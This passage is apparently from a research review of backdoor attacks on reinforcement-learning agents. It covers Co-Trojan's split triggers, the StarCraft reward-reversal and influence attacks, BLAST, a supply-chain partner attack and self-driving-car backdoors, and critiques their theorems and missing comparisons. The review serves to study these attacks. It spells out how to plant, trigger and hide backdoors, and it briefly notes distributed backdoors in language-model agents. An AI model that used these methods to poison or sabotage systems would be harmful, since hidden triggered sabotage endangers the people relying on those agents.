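*Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) describes an attack that also uses trigger actions but requires less access, since the attacker needs no private information about the victim's training. The attacker uses implicit rewards to encourage the victim to make poor choices in response to those actions. The attack worked in both competitive and cooperative settings and matched the performance of TrojDRL and BACKDOORL.

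### A backdoor assembled from shared policies

In *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, Gao, Zou and colleagues (2024) divided the backdoor among several attackers. Their method, Co-Trojan, applies to agents that each train in their own environment and periodically share their policies to learn faster. Unlike a StarCraft squad, these agents need not act together after training. The word "cooperative" in the paper's title refers to the attackers.

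The basic idea comes from a maze in which a benign agent looks for the shortest path. An attacker trains in a version of the maze where an invisible obstacle blocks that path, appearing when the attacker comes close and disappearing when it moves away. The attacker learns to take a longer route and shares this policy with the benign agent, which then takes the longer route too, even though its own maze has no obstacle. The attacker's policy differs so much from a normal one that the benign agent might reject it.

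Gao and colleagues therefore split the obstacle into left and right halves and gave one half to each of two attackers. Neither half blocks the path completely, so each attacker learns a policy close to the normal one. After learning from both, the benign agent avoids the passage as if the whole obstacle were there.

The maze example shows how attackers could divide harmful knowledge, but the result is not a backdoor in the usual sense because the benign agent takes the longer route even without a trigger. Ordinary testing would therefore reveal the damage.

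The maze result also needs more than a simple average of policies. Gao and colleagues define the shared policy as

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi_i(a \mid s)$$

where $N$ is the number of policies. If both attackers' policies choose the short route at a fork, their average also chooses the short route. Something else must produce the detour, perhaps further training or the information about rewards and transitions that the agents can also share.

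### Splitting the trigger into directions

The general method treats each state as a list of $D$ numbers, or a point in $D$-dimensional space. Gao and colleagues take the states that an optimal policy normally visits and calculate their covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers vary together. Its eigenvectors $u_1, \dots, u_D$ are perpendicular directions, ordered from the one along which the states vary most to the one along which they vary least.

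The first $d$ directions form the "safe subspace" $E$, which contains most of the variation in normal states. (This $E$ is unrelated to the network in the previous attack.) The remaining directions form $E^\perp$, and the trigger is a shift $f$ within them. Normal states vary little in these directions, so a policy can learn to respond unusually there without changing its ordinary behaviour much.

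The attackers then divide $E^\perp$ into blocks:

$$E_i^\perp = \mathrm{span}(u_{t_{i-1}+1}, \dots, u_{t_i}), \qquad t_0 = d$$

Here $t_i$ is the number of the last direction in attacker $i$'s block. With ten directions, a safe subspace of six and two attackers, one attacker could use directions 7 and 8 and the other could use 9 and 10. Each trains a policy to respond to its own fragment $f_i$ of the trigger. The complete trigger is the average of the fragments, $f = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i f_i$, and the assembled policy is

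$$\pi_g^\dagger = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi_i\big(s_t + f_i(s_{0:t})\big)$$

where $s_{0:t}$ is the sequence of states up to step $t$, since a fragment may depend on earlier events.

Averaging policies could combine the fragments. Suppose two attackers each have a policy that normally never turns left but always does when its own fragment is present. The averaged policy turns left half the time when one fragment is present and every time when both are. Each policy must respond to its own fragment and ignore the other, because an agent in play receives only one observation, which both policies share.

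Including clean policies in the average would weaken the effect. If the learner averaged those two policies with eight that never turn left, the complete trigger would produce a left turn only 20% of the time. In the setting Gao and colleagues describe, benign agents also share clean policies, but the formula for the assembled backdoor averages only the poisoned ones.

### What the theorem guarantees

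Gao and colleagues present a theorem stating that a suitable division of the trigger makes the assembled policy closely approximate the intended backdoor. It rests on three main assumptions:

- Normal states extend only a limited distance into $E^\perp$.
- Triggers lie in $E^\perp$, and the average length of a triggered state, measured from the origin, is at most $B$.
- The policy is $L$-Lipschitz, which means that moving the state by a distance $x$ changes the action probabilities by at most $Lx$ in total.

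The proof also assumes that repeated training and sharing make the agents' policies converge to a single policy $\pi$. It then compares the intended response to the complete trigger with the average response to the fragments:

$$\left\lVert \pi(s+f) - \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi(s+f_i) \right\rVert \leq 2LB$$

By the Lipschitz assumption, the response to fragment $i$ differs from the intended response by at most $L \lVert f - f_i \rVert$. Two states within a distance $B$ of the origin are at most $2B$ apart, so the responses differ by at most $2LB$. This step treats $B$ as a limit on every triggered state, although the assumption about $B$ limits only the average.

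This bound does not guarantee that the backdoor works. It is a constant that does not shrink with more training or more attackers, and it provides no information once $LB$ reaches 1, because two sets of action probabilities can differ by at most 2 on this measure.

A policy with no backdoor can satisfy the same bound. Suppose a policy ignores the trigger and continues to act as if the state were $s$. If $s$ is also within $B$ of the origin, then $s$ and $s+f$ are at most $2B$ apart, and the Lipschitz assumption gives

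$$\lVert \pi(s+f) - \pi(s) \rVert \leq 2LB$$

The theorem can therefore hold even if the assembled policy does not react to the trigger at all. A useful guarantee would have to show that the averaging error is smaller than the change the trigger is supposed to cause.

The evidence that Co-Trojan works comes from two Atari games, Breakout and Seaquest. The backdoor makes the paddle miss the ball in Breakout and makes the submarine dive uncontrollably in Seaquest. Gao and colleagues compared Co-Trojan with TrojDRL under strong targeted, weak targeted and untargeted poisoning. In each case, the trigger clearly lowered the score, and the effect was similar to TrojDRL's.

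The paper presents these results as training curves and gives no table of scores. It also does not test a detector on the fragments, so its claim that they are harder to detect than a complete backdoor rests on the argument that each fragment changes a policy less.

### When several attackers interfere

Research on image classifiers suggests that backdoors from several sources may interfere with each other. *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In* (Datta, Martinovic and colleagues, 2021) tested up to five attackers poisoning the training data of one classifier, each using a different pattern of random pixels as a trigger. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the first attacker succeeded 85.0% of the time alone. That rate fell to 45.3% with a second attacker and to 10.0% with five, the rate expected from random guessing.

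Raising the poison rate did not let all five attackers succeed at once. When one attacker raised its poison rate from 0.2 to 0.4, its success rate rose to 53.3%, while the other four attackers' success rates fell below 10%. When all five raised their poison rates to 0.9, none had a success rate above 8.3%.

Datta and Shadbolt (2022) found the same effect on a larger scale in *Backdoors Stuck At The Frontdoor*. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 89.8% with one attacker and averaged 12.1% with 100. Larger networks did not help the attackers, even though they might be expected to have room for more backdoors.

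The main exception occurred when all the attackers targeted the same wrong label. In one test, 100 attackers with different random patterns reached an average success rate of 99.8%, compared with 20.4% when their target labels varied. Their patterns overlapped, and Datta and Shadbolt suggest that the network learned the shared parts as a single trigger. When attackers with the same target used orthogonal patterns, designed to have as little in common as possible, the success rate was only 23.8%. In the 2021 experiment, however, five attackers with random patterns interfered with one another even though they all targeted the label "bird".

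Co-Trojan uses orthogonal fragments, the arrangement that did badly in these tests, but the comparison is indirect. The image attackers poisoned one shared dataset, and the researchers tested each trigger separately. Co-Trojan's attackers train separate policies, which the learner then combines, and they want one backdoor that responds to all the fragments together. The classifier results show that orthogonal triggers can still interfere with each other, but they don't show that Co-Trojan must fail. Varying the number of Co-Trojan attackers would test directly whether its fragments interfere.

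Interference also does not restore normal behaviour. *Low-Loss Subspace Compression for Clean Gains against Multi-Agent Backdoor Attacks* (Datta and Shadbolt, 2022) points out that the affected classifier labels triggered images at random, so it usually gets them wrong. If the same happened in reinforcement learning, an attacker who needed one particular action would fail, but one who only wanted the agent to perform badly might still succeed.

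### Triggers that no agent sees in full

No published attack on reinforcement-learning teams appears to use a trigger that requires several teammates to each observe part of it. In the StarCraft attacks, a single backdoored agent observes the whole "spatiotemporal" trigger. MARNet and the attack by Chen, Qiu and Zhang involve several backdoored agents, but each agent reacts to its own observations.

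Some attacks on image classifiers are closer examples. Datta and Shadbolt describe two. In one, by Xie and colleagues (2020), a single attacker splits a trigger pattern among several participants in a shared training process. The other, by Xue and colleagues (2020), activates only when every part of a trigger is present. Both attacks target a single classifier that receives the whole image, so it can detect all the parts itself.

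Agents that act separately have no such common view. Suppose one agent sees event A, another sees event B, and the attacker wants them to misbehave only if both events occur. Without communication, neither agent knows what the other has seen. The first agent could respond to A with a distinctive movement, which the second could learn to recognise as part of its own trigger. The second agent would then detect the whole trigger by seeing both B and the movement.

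Alternatively, each agent could respond to its own event with a mistake that is harmless alone but serious when combined with the other agent's mistake. For example, two agents might each leave a guard post when an enemy can get through only if both posts are empty. Neither agent would need to know about the other's event, but each would behave oddly whenever its own event occurred. Language-model agents can often exchange messages, which makes it easier to combine separate pieces of a backdoor. *Collaborative Shadows* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies distributed backdoors in such systems.

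## How training lets one backdoored agent defeat its team

After a backdoored agent detects its trigger, it still has to make its team lose while its clean teammates fight normally. On the 8m map, one Marine supplies an eighth of the squad's firepower. In the clean battle that Yu and colleagues analyse, four of the eight Marines survive, so the squad had some strength to spare and might still have won if one Marine had merely stopped shooting.

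Both StarCraft attacks address this problem through the backdoored agent's reward during the attack period. One part rewards the agent for harming the team, and the other rewards it for actions that change what its teammates do.

### Reversing the team's reward

Let $R_t$ be the team's reward at step $t$, which lies between $R_{min}$ and $R_{max}$. During the attack period, Yu and colleagues replace it with

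$$r^e_t = R_{max} + R_{min} - R_t$$

The backdoored agent gets the most reward when its team does worst. If rewards run from 0 to 10, the agent receives 2 for a step in which the team earns 8, and 10 for a step in which the team earns nothing.

Chen, Qiu and Zhang changed the sign of the reward, which would turn 8 into −8. Reversal instead keeps the malicious rewards within the normal range, which Yu and colleagues expect to do less damage to the agent's ordinary play.

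The two versions also differ when a battle can end early. With the sign changed, no step gives a reward above 0, so the agent loses nothing by ending the battle quickly. With reversal, every step on which the team does no damage gives the maximum reward, and the rewards stop when the battle ends. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, twenty such steps would give a total of 200 in this example, while a defeat after five would give 50. Reversal thus encourages the agent to keep its team from doing damage, which is not quite the same as making it lose quickly. Neither StarCraft paper discusses this difference.

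With a shared reward, an agent often has trouble learning the effect of its own actions, and reversing the reward does not fix this. If seven teammates keep shooting, the team's reward stays high and the reversed reward stays low, almost regardless of what the eighth Marine does. The agent may learn to hold its own fire without discovering that it could also disrupt the others. Yu and colleagues therefore added a second term.

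### Counting the teammates that change their actions

The second term counts how many teammates choose a different action on the next step because of what the backdoored agent has just done. If the backdoored agent is number $k$ in a team of $n$, the count is

$$r^I_t = \sum_{i \neq k} d(\hat{a}_{i,t+1}, a_{i,t+1})$$

$a_{i,t+1}$ is the action teammate $i$ would take next if agent $k$ had acted as a clean agent, and $\hat{a}_{i,t+1}$ is the action it takes after agent $k$'s backdoored action. The function $d$ is 0 if the two actions are the same and 1 if they differ. On 8m, the count runs from 0 to 7.

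The attacker needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state, because a single run of a battle can show the effect of only one of the two actions being compared. At each step of the attack period, the procedure saves the state and lets the whole team act, with a clean policy choosing agent $k$'s action. It records what each teammate would do next, then restores the saved state. The backdoored policy then chooses agent $k$'s action while the teammates repeat the actions they took the first time. Any difference in the teammates' next choices must come from agent $k$'s action, because everything else is the same.

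The simulator has to restore the teammates' recurrent memories along with the units' positions and health. Otherwise, the teammates would start the second run with information from the discarded one still in memory. Comparing two separate battles would not work, since the teammates might act differently for many unrelated reasons.

The comparison measures only the backdoored agent's influence on its teammates. A correlation between the agents' actions would also rise when the backdoored agent reacted to its teammates, which does not help the attacker.

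The method is most reliable with VDN and QMIX because their policies always choose the same action in the same situation. If the procedure samples actions from a MAPPO policy at random, two samples can differ and raise the count even when the backdoored agent has had no influence.

The teammates' policies stay fixed during this training, so the backdoored agent can influence them only by changing what they observe, for example by moving, blocking a path or leaving an enemy alive.

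### Weighing harm against influence

The complete reward during the attack period is a weighted average:

$$r_t = (1-\lambda)\, r^e_t + \lambda\, r^I_t$$

The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. The agent receives only the reversed reward at 0 and only the influence term at 1. Yu and colleagues first rescale the influence term to the same range as the reversed reward, since otherwise the term with the larger values would dominate.

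Suppose, purely for illustration, that both terms run from 0 to 10 and that the backdoored Marine can choose among three actions:

| Action | Team's reward | Reversed reward | Teammates that change action | Influence term | Combined, $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop shooting | 6 | 4 | 0 of 7 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Walk away in view of the team | 5 | 5 | 4 of 7 | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| Draw the team onto a weaker enemy | 9 | 1 | 6 of 7 | 8.6 | 4.8 |

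The reversed reward slightly favours walking away over stopping, by 5 to 4. The combined reward favours it much more strongly, by 5.4 to 2.0, because walking away also disrupts the teammates. The influence term counts every change in a teammate's action equally, whether the teammate switches to a better target or runs from the fight. So with the influence term alone, the best choice is to draw the team onto a weaker enemy, which helps the team.

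These are rewards for a single step. Over a whole attack period, the agent can also learn actions that do damage gradually, such as leading teammates into a bad position.

### Steering teammates towards a bad situation

In BLAST, Fang and colleagues kept the influence term but replaced the reversed reward. Their new term pays the agent for making its teammates' next observations resemble those from a bad moment in an earlier battle:

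$$r^{FS}_t = -\sum_{i \neq k} \lVert \hat{o}_{i,t+1} - o^{fail}_i \rVert$$

The vector $\hat{o}_{i,t+1}$ is what teammate $i$ observes after the backdoored agent acts, and $o^{fail}_i$ is that teammate's target observation. The double bars mean the straight-line distance between the two vectors. The reward rises as the teammates' observations get closer to their targets.

To find the targets, the attacker runs the team with clean policies, or with random ones to reach more varied situations, and records every step. The attacker then picks the step with the lowest team reward and uses what each teammate observed immediately afterwards as that teammate's target. The targets therefore all describe the same situation.

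This term gives the backdoored agent feedback even when the team's reward does not change. The agent gets some reward when a teammate drifts halfway towards a bad position, although the team may not suffer for several more steps. The term also needs no rewinding, because it uses only the observations that follow the agent's actual action.

But a low reward is a crude sign of failure. In the StarCraft version that Fang and colleagues use, a defeat earns 0, and so does any step on which no enemy loses health. The lowest-reward step might therefore come from a squad about to die or from one that has not yet reached the enemy. Ties also occur in Pursuit, where every step on which the team neither touches nor catches an evader earns the same small penalty. Fang and colleagues give no rule for choosing among tied steps. The "failure observation" in the method's name may therefore not show a failure,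 though either kind of target could help the attacker, since a squad that never reaches the enemy cannot win.

### Retraining one agent among fixed teammates

Both attacks retrain one agent's clean policy and leave its teammates' policies fixed. An attacker who contributes only one agent cannot retrain the teammates, because they belong to other people.

Fixed teammates also make the training easier. The backdoored agent trains with the same policies it will meet afterwards, so sabotage that works in the simulator should keep working. If the teammates learned too, they might adapt to the sabotage or, if they received the malicious rewards, learn to sabotage the team themselves. The influence term would also lose its fixed baseline, since a teammate's action could change because of its own learning.

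The attack may work less well outside the experiments, where teammates may have different policies from those used in training. Neither StarCraft paper tests a backdoored agent with such teammates, for example ones their owner has retrained from a different random seed. These teammates might not follow a Marine that walks away.

The attacker must also preserve the agent's normal skill, because the agent could forget how to fight if every training episode contained an attack. The procedure therefore inserts the trigger into only a small share of episodes, called the poisoning rate, and stores clean and poisoned episodes separately. At a poisoning rate of 5%, about one update in twenty uses a batch of poisoned episodes, and the rest use clean ones.

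The separate stores prevent training batches from missing the rare poisoned episodes. The researchers trained on batches of 32 episodes. If they had drawn these from a single store in which 5% of the episodes were poisoned, about one batch in five would have contained no poisoned episodes.

In both studies, the team's win rate in clean episodes dropped at first and then recovered nearly to its original level, while its win rate in triggered episodes kept falling. The early drop suggests that the malicious rewards disturb normal play until the agent learns to tell clean episodes from triggered ones.

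### What each term contributes

Both papers tested the terms separately on 8m with a VDN team. They define the attack success rate as the relative fall in the team's winning rate, from 95.6% for a clean team. A success rate of 79.1% therefore means that the team still wins about 20 triggered battles in 100. The table converts the other rates in the same way:

| Reward during the attack period | Yu and colleagues: success rate | Battles won per 100 | Fang and colleagues: success rate | Battles won per 100 |
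|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm term alone ($\lambda = 0$) | 79.1% | 20 | 84.4% | 15 |
| Influence term alone ($\lambda = 1$) | 13.2% | 83 | 16.4% | 80 |
| Both equally ($\lambda = 0.5$) | 91.6% | 8 | 96.7% | 3 |

The harm term is the reversed reward in the 2024 attack and the distance to the target observations in BLAST. Either version causes most of the damage on its own. Adding the influence term makes the team lose another 12 battles in 100 in both studies. Replacing the reversed reward with BLAST's distance term makes it lose about 5 more, with or without the influence term. Neither paper reports a margin of error, so the 5-battle difference is less certain than the 12-battle one, which appeared twice.

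The influence term barely works on its own, as expected, because it rewards both good and bad changes in teammates' actions. An agent can apparently change its teammates' actions often without making them lose. The term is useful only alongside a reward for harm, where it favours harmful actions that also disrupt the rest of the team.

Yu and colleagues also tested intermediate weights, and repeated the experiment with QMIX:

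| $\lambda$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, VDN | 79.1% | 90.6% | 91.6% | 68.6% | 13.2% |
| Success rate, QMIX | 69.0% | 82.4% | 90.7% | 70.0% | 11.2% |

With VDN, giving the influence term a weight of 0.2 achieves almost the full benefit, and a weight of 0.8 makes the attack less effective than using no influence term. The influence term hurts the QMIX team more, reducing its win rate in triggered battles from about 30% with reversal alone to 9% with equal weights.

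The influence term may produce this gain by teaching the agent a kind of sabotage it would not otherwise find. Or it may just help the agent find the same sabotage sooner, because the term rewards the agent immediately, while the harm from a bad position takes several steps to appear. Training the agent for longer with the harm term alone would help to distinguish these explanations. If the success rate caught up, the influence term would mainly be shortening training.

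The experiments also do not include a comparison in which one agent does nothing during the attack period. Without it, the figures do not show how many battles were lost because the team was missing one fighter and how many because of the effect on the other seven.

The loss in normal performance was small in every test. The two papers use the same name for different measures of this loss. Yu and colleagues use the winning rate, and Fang and colleagues use the episode reward. Winning rates are available in both papers, and for VDN on 8m with equal weights, the loss in winning rate without a trigger was 3.7% in the 2024 attack and 2.0% in BLAST.

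### How much poisoning the attack needs

Fang and colleagues tried poisoning rates of 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%. Higher rates made the attack more successful but hurt the team's performance more when the trigger was absent, because the agent got more practice at sabotage and less at normal play. Fang and colleagues considered 5% the best balance and used it on 8m, though 2% was enough for their attack on 2s3z.

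These rates are percentages of episodes, and only the steps in a poisoned episode's attack period have malicious rewards. If a battle on 8m lasts about 31 steps and the attack period covers 20 of them, a 5% poisoning rate alters the reward on roughly 3% of all steps. That is more than a hundred times the share that Kiourti and colleagues altered in their Atari attack, although they trained their agent from scratch and used an instant trigger.

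A participant who retrains a policy in private can poison more and more episodes, unobserved, until the agent's normal performance suffers too much.

### Rewarding the victim through a training partner

Both StarCraft attacks require the attacker to rewrite the backdoored agent's rewards, but the supply-chain attack in *Fox in the Henhouse* does not. Developers often train an agent with ready-made partners or opponents, such as the other drivers in a traffic simulator. The attacker supplies one of these and influences the victim only through the supplied agent's legal moves. The victim's developer runs the training and computes every reward honestly.

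In a competitive game, the supplied agent usually plays to win. It occasionally performs the trigger, for example by doing nothing for four steps, and watches how the victim responds. A small network infers the victim's actions from changes on the screen with over 99.5% accuracy. If the victim happens to perform the action sequence the attacker wants, the supplied agent starts losing on purpose. In Pong it avoids the ball, and in Boxing it moves its head into the victim's fist. Once it has given away a set amount of reward, it returns to normal play.

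The victim thus learns from real rewards that a certain response to the trigger works well. The StarCraft attacks change the reward recorded for an action, whereas the supply-chain attack changes what happens after the action.

The researchers tested the attack on three Atari games, using two learning algorithms and networks with and without a recurrent layer. The supplied agent had a 3% chance of starting the trigger at each opportunity. An attack counted as successful if the victim performed the chosen actions after a trigger, so the success rates are not comparable with those from StarCraft. The Atari rates ranged from 31.4% to 91.3% across the twelve combinations, and only one exceeded 90%. With the same game and algorithm, recurrent networks were always more vulnerable than non-recurrent ones, probably because the reward for obeying the trigger arrives some time later.

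That best case was Boxing with a recurrent network. The victim's average return was 82.6 without triggers, 75.1 when its opponent spent 5% of the game performing them, and 13.1 when the opponent spent 30%.

The attack also has less control over what the victim learns. In Pong, the trained victim repeated one move three times after 62% to 67% of triggers, but performed mixed sequences, such as down, up, down, only 22% to 24% of the time. An attacker who can rewrite rewards can instead reward an outcome, as the StarCraft attacks do, and leave the agent to find the actions that produce it.

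A teammate cannot reward the victim by losing, because the two share the result. In the cooperative version, the supplied agent therefore punishes the victim by playing badly for a while whenever the victim fails to perform the chosen actions after a trigger. It plays normally if the victim complies.

The researchers describe their cooperative results as preliminary. In two-against-two Pong, they placed the attacker's agent on the victim's team. When the trigger had a 3% chance of starting, the victim obeyed 41.7% of triggers. Its average return fell from 10.0 without triggers to 3.3 when its partner spent 30% of the game performing them. Some of this loss comes from having a partner that stands still, but with the same partner, the return of an agent without the backdoor fell only from 12.1 to 10.4.

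The same figures show that an attacker who leaves the rewards unchanged sacrifices some of the victim's performance even without triggers. The backdoored victim then earned 10.0, against 12.1 for a clean agent, a loss of 17%. A developer who had trained a clean agent for comparison could notice a gap of this size.

One supplied agent can also plant backdoors in several victims at once. In the competitive version of the four-player game, it trained both members of the opposing team to respond to the trigger. The success rates were 39.3% and 37.7%, compared with 42.1% when it targeted only one.

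The supplied agent must keep count of its rewards and switch between different ways of playing, which an ordinary neural network policy does not do, so the attacker has to deliver it with extra program code. This is a practical weakness of the attack, because a developer who inspected the code might ask what it was for.

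## What the experiments in games and control tasks found

Both StarCraft attacks made teams lose at least 80% of the battles in which the trigger appeared. It is less clear how much of this damage came from misleading the teammates, because the experiments lack some of the comparisons needed to separate this from other causes. Researchers have also planted backdoors in simulated cars and a real robot, but almost always in one machine rather than in a team.

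### The test environments

Fang and colleagues tested BLAST against VDN, QMIX and MAPPO teams on each of three StarCraft maps: 3m, with three Marines per side, 2s3z, with five units per side, and 8m, with eight Marines per side. They used the five-step trigger on 8m and 2s3z and a four-step one on 3m. The attack period was 20 steps on 3m and 8m and 40 on 2s3z. Yu and colleagues had tested the 2024 attack only on 8m, against VDN and QMIX.

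In the second environment, Pursuit, eight pursuers chase ten evaders around a grid. When pursuers fully surround an evader, each of them earns 5 and the evader disappears. A pursuer also earns 0.01 for touching an evader and loses 0.01 every time step. No enemy can destroy the team, so sabotage shows up as slower captures and a lower reward.

### Measuring the damage

The attack success rate in both papers, the relative fall in the winning rate, is

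$$\text{ASR} = \frac{W_{clean} - W_{trig}}{W_{clean}}$$

$W_{clean}$ is the winning rate of a clean team in battles without the trigger, and $W_{trig}$ is the winning rate of the team with the backdoored agent when the trigger appears. On 8m with VDN, the winning rate falls from 95.6% to 3.1%, so the attack success rate is $(95.6 - 3.1)/95.6$, or about 97%.

Fang and colleagues also report the relative fall in episode reward, which gives a different impression of the same battles. With VDN on 8m, the average reward drops by only 48.6%, from 19.55 to 10.05, because a losing team still earns rewards for the enemies it damages and kills before it dies.

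These rewards give a rough idea of how close the battles were. The benchmark's usual scoring gives one point for each unit of health removed, adds the bonuses for kills and victory, and rescales the total so that a perfect battle earns 20. If Fang and colleagues kept this scoring, the VDN team destroyed the equivalent of between five and six of the eight enemy Marines in an average defeat on 8m, but less than one of the three enemies on 3m, where the reward fell to 2.73. The attack success rates, 96.7% on 8m and 100% on 3m, don't show that the defeats were fairly close on one map and heavy on the other.

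### Results by map and algorithm

The table gives the percentage of battles won in BLAST's nine tests:

| Map | Algorithm | Clean team | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, with trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | VDN | 97.4 | 95.5 | 0 | 100.0% |
| 3m | QMIX | 98.3 | 95.2 | 0 | 100.0% |
| 3m | MAPPO | 97.5 | 94.1 | 13.2 | 86.5% |
| 2s3z | VDN | 95.1 | 93.6 | 4.3 | 95.5% |
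| 2s3z | QMIX | 95.9 | 92.8 | 1.9 | 98.0% |
| 2s3z | MAPPO | 97.9 | 90.8 | 16.7 | 83.0% |
| 8m | VDN | 95.6 | 93.7 | 3.1 | 96.7% |
| 8m | QMIX | 96.8 | 93.5 | 4.6 | 95.1% |
| 8m | MAPPO | 97.5 | 91.6 | 18.4 | 81.1% |

The algorithm mattered more than the size of the team. The attack was weaker against MAPPO teams, which still won 13% to 18% of triggered battles, while VDN and QMIX teams never won more than 5%. The backdoor was also easier to notice in MAPPO teams, because it lowered their winning rate by 3.4 to 7.1 percentage points when no trigger was present, compared with 1.5 to 3.3 for the other two.

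Fang and colleagues conclude that MAPPO is somewhat more robust but do not explain why. One possible reason is that MAPPO's random choice of actions makes the measure of influence on teammates noisier. Another is that MAPPO normally learns from fresh episodes, whereas the published attack procedure draws its poisoned episodes from a store of past ones. If either explanation is right, a backdoor training method designed for MAPPO might remove this difference in robustness.

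On 8m, BLAST did more damage than the 2024 attack. Teams backdoored by the earlier attack still won about 8% of triggered battles with VDN and 9% with QMIX. Both papers report the same win rates for their clean teams, so they probably started from the same trained policies. BLAST therefore extends the earlier result but does not independently confirm it.

The two papers calculate "clean performance variance" differently, so for normal play only the losses in winning rate can be compared. With QMIX, the loss was 3.9% in the 2024 attack and 3.4% in BLAST, a smaller difference than with VDN.

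BLAST reports a 4.6% relative loss in winning rate for VDN on 2s3z without the trigger, but the winning rate it reports falls from 95.1% to 93.6%, a relative loss of only 1.6%. Either the percentage or one of the winning rates is wrong. If the winning rates are right, this was the smallest of the nine losses, although the paper gives 1.9% as the minimum. The other attack success rates and losses in winning rate match the underlying figures, apart from small rounding differences.

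### What the backdoored unit does

Both groups of researchers examined individual battles to see how the team loses. In the 8m battle described by Yu and colleagues, the backdoored Marine leaves the main fight as soon as the trigger is complete but stays where its teammates can see it. Marines 3 and 7 then move to worse positions or stop attacking in order to move, which leaves the remaining Marines with less support against the enemy's fire. All seven teammates die before the backdoored Marine does. Fang and colleagues saw the same pattern in battles on 8m and 2s3z.

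The clean teammates' actions also change when the attack period begins. In a normal battle, they concentrate their fire and kill the enemies one by one. In the poisoned battle, they do the same until the attack period, then spread their attacks over more targets, attack less and move more. Splitting their fire puts the team at a disadvantage because a damaged enemy shoots as hard as a healthy one until it dies.

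This behaviour fits the reward for changing teammates' actions, since a Marine that walked out of sight could not mislead them. But the researchers chose these few battles to illustrate the attack, and teammates might also move more and attack less because they are losing. A stronger test would count, over many battles, how often teammates move towards the departing unit within a step or two, before they start losing.

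### Slower captures in Pursuit

Fang and colleagues attacked VDN and QMIX teams in Pursuit and reported the results as training curves. During training, the average reward in triggered episodes gradually fell, while the reward in clean episodes returned to about its original level.

Fang and colleagues also compared one clean and one poisoned episode with the same random seed. Before the attack, the clean agents' rewards were the same in both. During the 40-step attack period, every clean agent earned less in the poisoned episode. Most did not recover quickly afterwards, and the team took longer to catch the remaining evaders. The researchers attribute this delay to the poor positions the backdoored agent had led its teammates into.

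Losing the help of one pursuer could explain much of the slowdown. An evader in open ground has four neighbouring cells, so eight pursuers can surround two evaders at once, but seven can surround only one. The slow recovery is better evidence that the teammates were out of position, but only if the backdoored agent returned to normal play when the attack period ended. If it kept misbehaving, that alone would cause the same delay.

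### The missing comparisons

Neither StarCraft paper reports how a clean team performs when an enemy makes the trigger moves. Fang and colleagues describe the attack success rate as a comparison of the clean and backdoored teams in battles with the trigger, but their formula takes the clean team's winning rate from battles without it. In principle, some of the fall in winning rate could come from the enemy's moves rather than the backdoor.

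This is unlikely to explain much. An enemy that spends several steps walking back and forth at the edge of an agent's view is not attacking during those steps, so the manoeuvre should, if anything, help a clean team. The explanation would still be easy to test, since that requires only the clean policies and the program that already controls the enemy unit.

A team with one plainly useless member would be a more revealing comparison. Lanchester's square law, a simple model of combat, gives a rough idea of what to expect. It assumes that every surviving unit keeps shooting, and it measures a side's strength as the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. If $A$ Marines, each $e$ times as effective as an enemy, defeat $B$ enemies, the number of survivors $A'$ satisfies

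$$eA'^2 = eA^2 - B^2$$

In the clean battle that Yu and colleagues analyse, eight Marines beat eight and four survive. This gives $16e = 64e - 64$, so the winning side's relative effectiveness is $e = 4/3$. Seven Marines with the same effectiveness would have a strength of $\frac{4}{3} \times 49$, or about 65, against the enemy's 64. One Marine could therefore turn a comfortable victory into an almost even fight just by walking away at the start.

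The estimate rests on one battle and a crude model. It probably overstates the effect of losing the backdoored Marine, which fights normally until step 11. If so, a useless teammate would not by itself bring the winning rate on 8m down to 3%, and the backdoored Marine must be doing further harm. On 3m, two Marines would need to be more than $9/4$, or 2.25, times as effective as their enemies to beat three, so the loss of one fighter could explain the attack's entire 100% success rate, even if the backdoored agent did not influence its teammates.

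The papers also do not report repeated training runs or the number of test battles. If each winning rate came from 100 battles, a rate near 95% would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so most of the drops in winning rate without a trigger for VDN and QMIX could be due to chance. But the rate without a trigger fell in all nine of BLAST's tests, which suggests that a small drop is real. The drop in triggered battles is far too large to be sampling error. Repeated training runs would show whether the training reliably produces a working backdoor or sometimes fails.

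The researchers also did not compare backdoors in different members of the team. This matters little on the Marine maps, where all the units are alike, but it may matter more on 2s3z, where Stalkers and Zealots have different roles. In the attack by Chen, Qiu and Zhang, a backdoored Marauder caused far more damage than a backdoored Marine on the same team.

The clean teammates do not learn after the attacker has trained the backdoored agent. A team that kept training after deployment would have little chance to learn a defence, because the trigger is rare, but its policies could still drift away from those used to train the backdoor.

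### Radio frequencies and road traffic

In one of the studies closer to practical control, *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-based Spectrum Management*, Zhang, Liu and Chen (2023) attacked a team of cooperating agents that manage the use of radio frequencies. According to Fang and colleagues, the attack puts a backdoor in every agent and uses a spectrum signal as an instant trigger. It does not depend on one agent misleading the rest.

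In the driving studies, the attack targets a single car. In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) simulated 21 vehicles on a 230-metre ring road, where small differences in speed grow into waves of braking and accelerating. They trained a controller for one self-driving car that removed these waves in about 50 seconds. Their triggers are combinations of the car's speed, the speed of the vehicle ahead and the gap between them. The driver ahead can produce these instant triggers by changing speed.

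One backdoor restarts the congestion. When the trigger appears, the car brakes at 2.1 m/s² and soon accelerates again, and the disturbance spreads through the traffic. A clean controller accelerates gently in the same situation, at 0.18 m/s². As in StarCraft, one compromised agent disrupts a whole group, but here the other vehicles follow a fixed model of human driving instead of learning as a team.

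The other backdoor makes the car hit the vehicle in front, so that the driver in front can claim on insurance. In one test, the car was travelling at 3.99 m/s, 2.17 metres behind a vehicle moving at 2.23 m/s. The backdoored controller accelerated at 0.78 m/s² and crashed about a second later. Wang and colleagues then ran the clean controller against the same manoeuvre, a comparison missing from the StarCraft papers. The clean controller braked at 2.98 m/s² and avoided the crash, so the manoeuvre alone does not explain the backdoored controller's crash.

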